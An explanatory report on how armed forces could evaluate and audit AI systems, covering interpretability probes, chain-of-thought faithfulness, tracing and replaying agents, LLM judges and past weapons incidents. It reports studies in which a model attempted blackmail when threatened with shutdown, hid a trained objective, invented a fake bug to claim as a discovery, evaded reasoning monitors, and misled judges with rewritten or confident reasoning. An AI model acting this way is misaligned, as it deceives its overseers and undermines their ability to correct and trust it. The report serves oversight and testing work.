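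One experiment with this method matters for anyone who relies on test results. Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that finds evidence of an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 percent of runs its written reasoning included a statement that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Statements that the scenario was a test appeared in 3 percent of runs after this change, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent).

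If the runs were independent, 180 clean runs would have suggested a rate below about 1.7 percent by the rule of three. The 7 percent is not an estimate for real use either, because the researchers had altered the model. The model still declined in most of the altered runs, but some of its good behaviour in the test depended on signs that it was a test. A military exercise with invented place names and tidy reports may contain similar signs, so good results in the exercise may partly depend on them.

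### Audits of models with hidden flaws

Auditors of a real system do not know whether it has a fault or what the fault might be. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic recreated this situation in an experiment. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores AI answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this objective from users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

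The result supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the three successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate.

In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. Tools that examined the models' internal states sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and collected its answers. Models trained on synthetic documents to have the hidden behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Marks's team had used synthetic documents, so their model may have been one of the easier cases.

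Anthropic's researchers later applied the Jacobian lens to Marks's model. As the model began answering ordinary prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias". Neither word ever appeared in the top 25 for a comparison model without the hidden objective. This is a good result for a screening tool, but it is weaker evidence than a blind audit would provide because the researchers already knew which words to look for.

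Developers also use such methods in their own safety work. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour before releasing it, and its researchers used the lens to examine several cases from the audit. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted a false one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens ranked "panic" and "fake" highly before the model had written anything about deception. A staff assistant would make the same kind of error if it invented a report to fill a gap. But these are selected cases, and they don't show how often the lens ranks "fake" highly when nothing is wrong.

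When the lens shows nothing suspicious, that is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The basic method covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for at most a tenth of their variation. The researchers do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through that part.

### Written reasoning as separate evidence

Many current models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps easily and without access to the model's weights. But the steps are text the model produced, so their faithfulness has to be tested like that of any other explanation.

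One test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models. Hints that reflected a user's opinion had one of the lowest disclosure rates of the six kinds, at 53.9 percent. For example, if an officer in a headquarters mentions in a prompt that the commander believes the northern road is clear, the assistant might agree and cite only the terrain.

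By a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. An army that keeps only the answers would lose most of these acknowledgements. Three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so the exact figures depend on how acknowledgement is judged.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and justifies each with a different argument.

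Asking the assistant directly whether it relied on a source has similar problems. Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's statement about itself counts as evidence only if it refers to that model and depends on the state it reports. None of the models tested met both conditions, and their answers changed with how the researcher framed the question. These models were far smaller than those a headquarters would use, but the conditions apply to any model.

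Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning is less able to detect bad behaviour. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

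The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, which it could sometimes do. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. A newer model can therefore behave better overall while its written reasoning becomes weaker evidence. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more processing without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

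### Could a probe support a claim about the staff assistant?

The army wants to claim that the assistant flags unsupported intelligence. The main evidence should be a count of the unsupported statements it flags. A probe can catch some of the statements the assistant misses. Intervening on the probe's direction can also help show whether the assistant flags statements because they lack support or because of something else, such as cautious wording.

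Ground truth is easier to obtain here than for the vehicle detector, because analysts can compare each statement with the reports the assistant received. But the comparison shows only whether the reports support a statement. If a report is ten years out of date, a summary that repeats it will count as supported even though it is wrong.

The army would need to do the following:

1. **Label examples.** Two analysts independently mark sentences from the assistant's own summaries and settle their disagreements. The set must include confident inventions and cautious but supported statements, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting caution. Sentences based on the same report must all go into the same set, or the probe may recognise the report.
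2. **Get access to the weights.** The probe needs the activations while the assistant is running, and an interface that returns only text does not provide them. The contract must therefore give the army this access or require the vendor to run the probe.
3. **Validate on operational text.** The test needs real summaries from units, places and periods that were absent from training, including long documents and local abbreviations. The army should fix the threshold beforehand and compare the probe with simpler checks, such as a second language model that reads the summary alongside the reports. If unsupported statements are rare, most of the probe's alarms may be false.
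4. **Test the cause.** Engineers remove the probe's direction, and random directions for comparison, and count how the assistant's flags change.
5. **Repeat the validation after every update.** The weights w fit the activations of one version of the model. In a new version, the same property may correspond to a different direction, so the old probe may give meaningless scores without any error message.

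The fifth step conflicts with Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of their release. If labelling and testing a probe took six weeks, the new model would be in use for at least 12 days before its probe was ready, even if work began on the day of release.

The value of the probe depends on how many errors it catches that the assistant misses. Suppose a test contains 100 unsupported statements. The assistant flags 70 and the probe detects 80, but 68 of those 80 are ones the assistant also flagged. The probe adds 12, so the two together find 82 and miss 18. Reporting only the probe's 80 percent detection rate would hide this overlap.

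The studies described here tested commercial and openly released models, mostly on exam questions, news articles and constructed scenarios. None comes from a defence deployment, so their results cannot replace a test on the army's own reports. An armed force may have published a test of this kind elsewhere.

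## How can the actions of AI agents be traced and replayed?

An armed force can trace an AI agent by logging each step it takes, the information it uses and what it stores in memory. To find out why the agent acted as it did, engineers can rerun the recorded situation with one thing changed. Researchers have tested some of these methods on commercial models and only proposed others. The methods' value in military command is largely unproven.

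### Why an agent is harder to judge than a detector

The vehicle detector draws boxes on video frames. Testers choose the frames and can judge each box separately. An agent chooses part of its own input by deciding which sensors and databases to query. It keeps information between sessions, so the same request can produce a different answer a week later. It also works in many steps, each of which affects the next. Testers therefore have to examine its trajectory, the ordered sequence of inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls and actions in one run.

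Small variations add up along a trajectory. If each step independently has a 98 percent chance of matching the same step in a reference run, the chance that all of them match is about 67 percent over 20 steps and about 36 percent over 50. Checking only the final answer can also miss a bad trajectory, for example if the agent found the correct answer in a database it had no permission to open.

The US military is already introducing such agents. The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. In the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents will present options to commanders "within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with three regional commands. Agent Network builds on command software from Palantir, whose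 work also underpins the Maven Smart System, and on agent-coordination software from a newer company, Lumbra.

The Department of War says that Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The announcement does not name the tests or list what the agents will log. Defense One (2026) quotes Pashkov, a commentator outside the programme, who warned of confident agents "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". He cited a company whose agent wiped a production database.

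The number of agents is growing too. CDAO (2026) reports that personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of them in the first six months of GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. People could not read the trajectories of that many agents, so software will have to do much of the checking.

### The review of 240 test practices

In an August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current tests can justify in agents used for military command. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, counting only assumptions that its description stated or directly implied. They then compared the resulting eight assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and delegation to other agents,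 and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

| Assumption behind current tests | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its sources while it runs |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | The system gains new tools and further agents after certification |
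| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent changes its priorities as the situation develops |
| A component behaves in the full system as it did alone | Agents exchange free text that no specification describes |
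| A human operator can supervise the system | The agent acts fast and changes over time, so the operator's understanding goes out of date |

One of the review's scenarios illustrates the first assumption. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, one hour before the main force goes into action. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" and samples only one might never examine the dangerous proposal.

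Richard and colleagues conclude that test results can satisfy every procedural requirement and still not support a claim about the agent in service. They think narrower claims may be possible if the methods for testing them mature. Of the ten they set out, four concern groups of agents. The other six are roughly that:

- commanders rely on the agent only for a stated role and context
- evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable
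- software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent carries them out
- testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal variation
- testers can trace that change to its cause and judge whether it was justified
- corrections reach everything that depends on the wrong information, within the time the mission allows.

The review covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The team found its interviewees through personal contacts and ran no experiments. Many of the methods suggested in the review come from preprints about other kinds of work.

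It also leaves out methods for showing that a human can supervise an agent. Richard and colleagues explain that such methods require studies of human operators, and that nobody can judge whether an operator relies too much on an agent without first measuring how the agent behaves. The omission is large because the Department of War's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders remain in charge.

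### An inference that becomes an observation

The picture assistant is an invented example based on the review's scenario of an agent that tracks ships for a naval task group across changes of watch. One night the radar loses contact 47, a vessel heading north, and the assistant guesses where the vessel has gone. After the watch changes, the assistant presents this guess to the relieving officer as a fact and recommends sending the helicopter elsewhere.

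A trajectory log records the steps in order:

| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 03:38 | Radar query | Contact 47 heading north at 12 knots |
| 03:52 | Radar query | No contact 47 |
| 03:53 | Reasoning | "Contact 47 has probably entered the northern channel" |
| 03:54 | Memory write, item 212 | "Contact 47 is in the northern channel" |
| 04:00 | Watch change | Handover summary repeats item 212 |
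| 04:20 | Memory read | Item 212 and 39 others |
| 04:20 | Recommendation | Send the helicopter east to identify contact 52 |

The error happened at 03:54, when the assistant dropped the word "probably". An investigator who compares item 212 with the radar results can see that no sensor detected the vessel in the channel. A log of the recommendations alone would not show this.

The log also shows that the assistant read item 212 before making the recommendation, but not whether the item affected the recommendation. The assistant's written reasoning cannot establish this either, because models often leave things that influenced them out of their written reasoning.

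Some systems already log an agent's tool calls and check them against rules and risk indicators, according to one of the experts Richard and colleagues interviewed. Engineers who use these checks to control an agent as it runs have to trade speed and cost against accuracy.

### Provenance graphs

The log for a whole watch could contain thousands of entries. A provenance graph makes the important ones easier to find by linking each piece of information to its sources:

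radar report, 03:38 → inference, 03:53 → memory item 212 → handover summary → recommendation

Item 212 links to an inference, whereas a real observation would link directly to a sensor report. The record of these links would reveal the error sooner than any other record, because software could search the whole picture for items that the assistant presents as observations but that have no direct link to a sensor. The software could then mark them for the relieving officer at 04:00, before anyone acted on them.

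According to Richard and colleagues, Souza and colleagues (2025) have extended an existing web standard for provenance to record an agent's prompts and tool calls almost in real time. But developers rarely record where each memory item came from. The system has to record the source when it creates the item, because the item's wording may not show that it began as a guess.

A provenance graph can also contain too many links. At 04:20 the model received 40 memory items, and unless the system records which ones it used, the graph has to connect all 40 to the recommendation. Each link then means only that the item could have had an effect. Provenance also doesn't establish that an item is accurate, since an item based on a false radar position would still have had a valid provenance record.

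The links also help when someone corrects the error. If the officer deletes item 212, the same claim remains in the handover summary and perhaps in another agent's memory, and the officer can use the graph to find these copies. Richard and colleagues cite work by Chao and colleagues (2026) on a related problem, in which an agent holds both an old memory and its replacement and cannot determine which is authoritative.

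### Repeated runs and behavioural drift

Before testing whether item 212 mattered, engineers need to know how much the assistant's answers vary when nothing changes. They restore its state at 04:20, with the same model version, settings, tools and memory, and run it 50 times. Suppose it recommends sending the helicopter east in 46 runs and north in 4.

Without this baseline, they could mistake random variation for an effect of an edit. If they ran the assistant once before and once after a harmless edit, the two answers would differ about 15 percent of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Published research has the same problem. Richard and colleagues cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), who found that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

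A baseline applies only to the situation that engineers repeated, so they need a new one for each decision they investigate.

Baselines also make it possible to detect behavioural drift, a change in how the agent works even though its software is the same. Suppose that, in trials, 50 percent of the picture assistant's queries went to ships' radars, 30 percent to aircraft and 20 percent to its own memory. This month the shares are 30, 20 and 50 percent. MI9, a monitoring framework that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares patterns of tool use with measures such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

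JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are the old and new shares for each tool, and m is their average. The result is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In this case it is about 0.07, which the navy would compare with the usual difference between two months. A large value would show that the assistant's tool use had changed, but not that it had become worse. For example, the ships may have switched off their radars to avoid detection, leaving the assistant with little to rely on but memory.

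### Replay with a changed memory

In record-and-replay, software saves every response the agent receives from outside, such as radar results, and supplies the same responses in later runs. Engineers can then repeat the 04:20 decision without the real radar. If they also replay the model's outputs, they get an exact copy of the original run, which helps them find faults in the surrounding software. To learn how the model would react to a change, they have to run it again.

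The engineers now edit the memory and keep everything else the same. They run each version 50 times, with these invented results:

| Memory | Recommends east | Recommends north |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 4 |
| Item 212 corrected to "last detected at 03:38, position since then estimated" | 9 | 41 |
| Item 212 unchanged, an irrelevant item reworded | 45 | 5 |

The correction lowers the share of runs that recommend east from 92 to 18 percent, a drop of 74 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 61 to 87). Rewording an irrelevant item makes almost no difference, so the assistant was not just reacting to any edit. Some of the corrected runs also recommend east, so the engineers can't be certain that the false observation in item 212 caused the recommendation that night, but it made that recommendation about five times as likely. The test also does not show that north was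 the right answer, which depends on where the vessel was.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment of this kind on eight models. They wrote 105 professional tasks and ran each one with no memories about the user, with neutral memories, and with memories of a personal preference unrelated to the task. In one task, the model had to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue, and the unrelated memory was that the user liked to skim novels. They measured the share of critical settings that were worse than in the runs with no memories. Averaged over five trials, this share ranged across the models from 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories and from 38 to 83 percent with the unrelated preferences.

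These figures do not show how often the problem occurs in normal use, because Dabas and colleagues refined the tasks over several rounds to make the effect as large as possible. Each task also involved only one tool. Richard and colleagues cite the experiment to show that an agent's accumulated memory can change its behaviour. It is good evidence that memory can do this, but Dabas and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, so the experiment did not cover memory that an agent had built up over weeks of operations.

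Dabas and colleagues found an error similar to the one in item 212. The three common memory programs they used often stored a preference without its context, and the model later received it as a general instruction. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings only from 50 to 33 percent, compared with 7 percent for neutral memories.

A replay can continue only while the recording contains answers to the agent's requests. With the corrected memory, the assistant might ask an aircraft to search the northern channel, a request it did not make that night. The recording has no answer to it, so the engineers have to stop there or invent one. They also need the original model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Replay tools for agents are very new, and the papers Richard and colleagues cite for them all date from 2026.

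### Comparison with a frozen copy

Engineers would replay the 04:20 decision only if someone already suspected a problem. A frozen copy of the assistant, with the model, settings and starting memory it had when certified, might reveal problems that nobody suspects. The navy would keep this copy, occasionally give it a sample of the inputs that the assistant in service had received, and compare the recommendations. If the two differ only in memory, frequent disagreement suggests that the memory is affecting the recommendations.

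Suppose the assistant and its frozen copy disagree on 30 of 200 inputs. When the navy runs the frozen copy twice on the same inputs, its answers differ on 16, so only about 14 of the 30 disagreements are more than normal variation. Even these may not be errors, because the frozen copy lacks useful memories that the assistant has, such as a report that a certain vessel is friendly. It will lack more of them the longer the assistant is in service. When the two agree, they may be making the same mistake, since they share a model. The frozen copy must also work from recorded data, or it might send its own requests to aircraft.

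Richard and colleagues propose this method but cite no test of it. Experiments support the use of repeated runs and controlled memory changes, but those experiments did not involve military command.

### Errors that pass between agents

The Department of War describes Agent Network as an interoperable network of agents, so one agent's mistake may become another's input. If the picture assistant reports to a planning agent that contact 47 is in the northern channel, the planning agent has no reason to treat this as a guess. Engineers can study the problem by fault injection, in which they put a known error into one agent's message and record which other agents repeat, question or ignore it. Richard and colleagues suggest choosing the errors with the help of a list of 14 common failures in groups of agents, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025.

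Testing each agent separately is not enough, because a combination can be unsafe even if its parts pass their tests. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), which Richard and colleagues describe, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, while each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a command system.

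### Language models as judges

A language model can do the first reading of many trajectories. It receives the log and written criteria, and judges whether the agent completed its task properly. Richard and colleagues cite some encouraging results. Zhuge and colleagues (2024) built a judge that gathers its own evidence and reported that it was nearly as reliable as human graders on software tasks. But when Lù and colleagues (2025) compared judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Weng and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the criteria without changing their meaning can change a judge's verdict.

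Judges can also rely on an agent's account of its work over the record of what it did. In *Gaming the Judge*, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the reasoning in 800 trajectories of agents working on websites, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one case the user wanted a hot-spring package from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent had selected 30 March. The judge had correctly marked the original run as a failure but marked the rewritten one as a success.

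The review reports that such rewriting can raise a judge's false-positive rate, the share of failed runs it marks as successes, by up to 90 percent in relative terms. For GPT-4o, one of the nine judges, the most effective kind of rewriting added made-up signs of progress. It raised the rate by 27.3 percentage points, or 93.8 percent, which implies a rise from about 29 to about 56 percent. Relative figures can make a small change look large. Rewriting that blamed the website for problems raised o4-mini's rate by 117 percent, but only from about 6 to about 14 percent.

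The remedies helped only partly. When Khalifa and colleagues warned GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning, the increase fell from 27 to 18 points. Removing the reasoning from the log prevents this manipulation completely, but judges then recognised fewer real successes, up to 13 points fewer for o4-mini.

An agent's own reasoning style can have a similar effect without any later rewriting. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, the researchers told one agent to report problems faithfully and another to write confidently and play problems down. The agents succeeded about equally often, but two judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points. All these tests used websites, and an agent on a military network might mislead a judge more or less often. An enemy who could influence the agent's text could also mislead the judge deliberately.

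An ordinary program can check some claims in an agent's reasoning without a language model. If the picture assistant writes "radar confirms contact 47 in the northern channel" when there was no such radar result, a program can search the log and report that the result is missing. For judgements that a simple rule cannot make, Richard and colleagues consider model-based judges better suited to exploring results and choosing cases for human review than to certification. Before using a model-based judge even for these limited purposes, a navy should measure the judge's error rate on expert-graded trajectories, including failed runs with confident and misleading reasoning.

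## What can records establish after an incident, and about the people involved?

Recordings can establish what a system's sensors measured, what its software calculated and which buttons people pressed, if the system stores button presses. They can also show that witnesses remember an event wrongly. They are much weaker evidence of why somebody made a decision. A log of approvals can't show whether the approvers exercised judgement. Testers can check this by inserting a known number of errors and counting how many the approvers catch.

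Three cases involving US weapons, from 1988 to 2003, show what investigators could and could not settle. The weapons were highly automated but did not use machine learning. Engineers had written their rules, so investigators could in principle trace a fault to a particular calculation, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar and shares tracks with other ships. Its computers stored their data on magnetic tape, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared with the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

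| | What crew members reported | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before launch | About 7,800 feet, descending | Between 12,000 and 13,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code in the mode that civil aircraft use |

The tapes are strong evidence about the flight path because they contain two separate measurements of altitude, from the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder. Both measurements rose steadily until the missiles hit.

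The tapes also suggest where some of the false memories came from. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed his identification equipment at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Investigators could not verify which aircraft sent the signal.

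The records also do not show for certain why an enlisted sailor kept announcing that the airliner was descending, when his own screen would have shown it climbing. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested that, under stress, the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have confused the falling range with the altitude.

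Cox (2018) gives another explanation in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The system then switched the airliner to 4131, the number used by the frigate USS Sides, and 4474 was reassigned to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, when the captain asked about 4474, he received correct information about the jet, which was descending at 450 knots, instead of the airliner.

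The tapes partly support this. One operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew remembered for the airliner. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred because he found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out a mistake over the old number. However, Cox does not say which record contains the captain's question.

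The tapes recorded many operators' actions in detail. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missiles, while the officer who had to authorise it pressed the wrong buttons. But analysts could not extract data from the display system, so they could not determine what the people closest to the decision, the captain and two of his senior officers, had done at their consoles.

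Even a complete record might not have established why the captain fired. Two senior officers who had read the same investigation judged the importance of the last report of a rapid descent differently. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, given the remaining uncertainties and how little time was left.

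### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's investigative office, GAO, traces the failure to an error in how the software handled time.

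After first detecting a Scud, the radar calculates a small area of sky, called the range gate, in which to look for it next. The calculation uses the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software converted this count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, and the computer could keep only 24 bits, so each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks:

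3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move away from the target:

| Hours running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud would be outside the range gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances correspond to a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the Scud to stay inside the gate.

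Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but according to GAO, US commanders decided against using them because they believed a recorder could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them, and the data they gave the US Army exposed the problem. GAO does not report whether a recorder ever shut a battery down, so its account does not show whether the American fear was justified.

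On 11 February the Patriot project office learned from the Israeli data that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 percent, and the shift grew in proportion to time:

8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours

Army officials did not do this calculation. They assumed that other users weren't running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system every few hours would have prevented the error from building up, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

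GAO based its conclusion on the battery's running time, the Israeli data and the program's code, which GAO's staff checked down to individual machine instructions. GAO does not cite a recording of the failed engagement, but the evidence is convincing because the same arithmetic gives the same error every time.

Better records might also have helped establish how well Patriot worked overall. In testimony two months later, GAO (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the Army project manager's assessment that Patriot had succeeded against 70 percent of the Scuds. One of the documents, a spreadsheet of engagements, contained inconsistent data.

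### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined these incidents and a third in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The board wrote in its public summary that there is "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

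The board still identified several weaknesses. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Batteries received little information from other air-defence systems, and some had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters. Crews had learned to trust software that was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. These findings explain why a shootdown was likely, but the summary does not show how much each weakness contributed to either one.

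In 2004, Hawley's team studied the human side for the Army Research Laboratory by reading documents from the official boards of inquiry, interviewing staff and watching crews train (*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, 2007). They found that earlier tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassifying aircraft, but this had not reached operators' training. Instead, the Patriot community encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had weakened.

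Hawley attributes the incidents to automation bias, an unjustified reliance on what an automated system recommends. The evidence about training makes this plausible. But his team set out to explain how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, and people who know an accident happened can easily overestimate how predictable it was. To show automation bias in a particular crew, an investigator would need to know what was on the screens, what contrary information the crew could have opened, and how much time they had.

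The figures also depend on what investigators count. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. Two hits in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005 percent. The rate per engagement helps someone decide how far to trust a Patriot's decision to fire, while the rate per sortie describes the risk to a pilot on one flight.

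### What a log shows about judgement

A log of the vehicle detector could contain four kinds of evidence about the analyst: how long each box was on the screen, what other information the analyst opened, which boxes the analyst rejected, and the reasons given. Each kind of evidence has both an innocent and a worrying interpretation.

An analyst who accepts after two seconds might not have looked, or the object might obviously have been a tank. One who takes forty seconds might have been studying the image carefully or talking on the telephone. A record that the analyst opened a second image shows that it appeared on the screen, but not that the analyst compared it with the first. Written reasons can be useful if they are specific, such as "tracks lead to a harvester", but if the software requires a reason for every decision, busy analysts may paste the same phrase each time.

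Patterns are more informative than single entries. If an analyst spends two seconds on clear and blurred images alike, or never opens another source when the detector's score is low, the army has a reason to investigate. Aboard Vincennes, the captain's main air-warfare adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own screen. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people making them. A record of which information he had displayed, and when, would have let investigators test his account.

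### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Suppose 95 percent of the detector's boxes really contain military vehicles. A careful analyst accepts 98 percent of the correct boxes and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.941

A second analyst accepts 94.1 percent of boxes without looking at them properly and rejects the rest at random. Both analysts have the same approval rate, but if 50 of 1,000 boxes are wrong, the first analyst lets about 10 errors through and the second about 47.

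The army can't use the approval rate to tell the analysts apart, even if it knows the detector's accuracy, because the rate depends on both how often an analyst accepts correct boxes and how often the analyst accepts wrong ones, and the army knows neither. A better detector makes the problem worse because it makes fewer errors for analysts to catch.

Later checks of real boxes could separate the two quantities, but because of verification bias, the army would rarely learn whether a rejected box was wrong.

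### Seeding errors of known number

Testers can avoid this problem by seeding recorded video with false boxes and recording how the analyst responds. Suppose each analyst sees 760 ordinary boxes and 40 seeded errors. On average, the careful analyst would accept 8 of the errors and the routine approver about 38. The 95 percent confidence intervals for their acceptance rates would be about 9 to 36 percent and 83 to 99 percent, so the difference is clear. With only five seeded errors, they would probably accept one and five, and the intervals would overlap.

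The test must also measure how many correct boxes each analyst accepts. Otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Obvious errors, such as a box on an empty road, would make everyone look careful. False detections that audits have already found, such as harvesters on hazy mornings, are a better choice. Before the test, a panel with plenty of time should confirm that each error is visible in the information the analyst will have, because accepting an error that nobody could recognise is not evidence of carelessness.

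Frequent seeding can also make analysts more alert. In this example, it roughly doubles the share of wrong boxes, from 5 to almost 10 percent. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when 1 percent did. A test with many seeded errors may therefore overestimate how many rare errors analysts catch in service.

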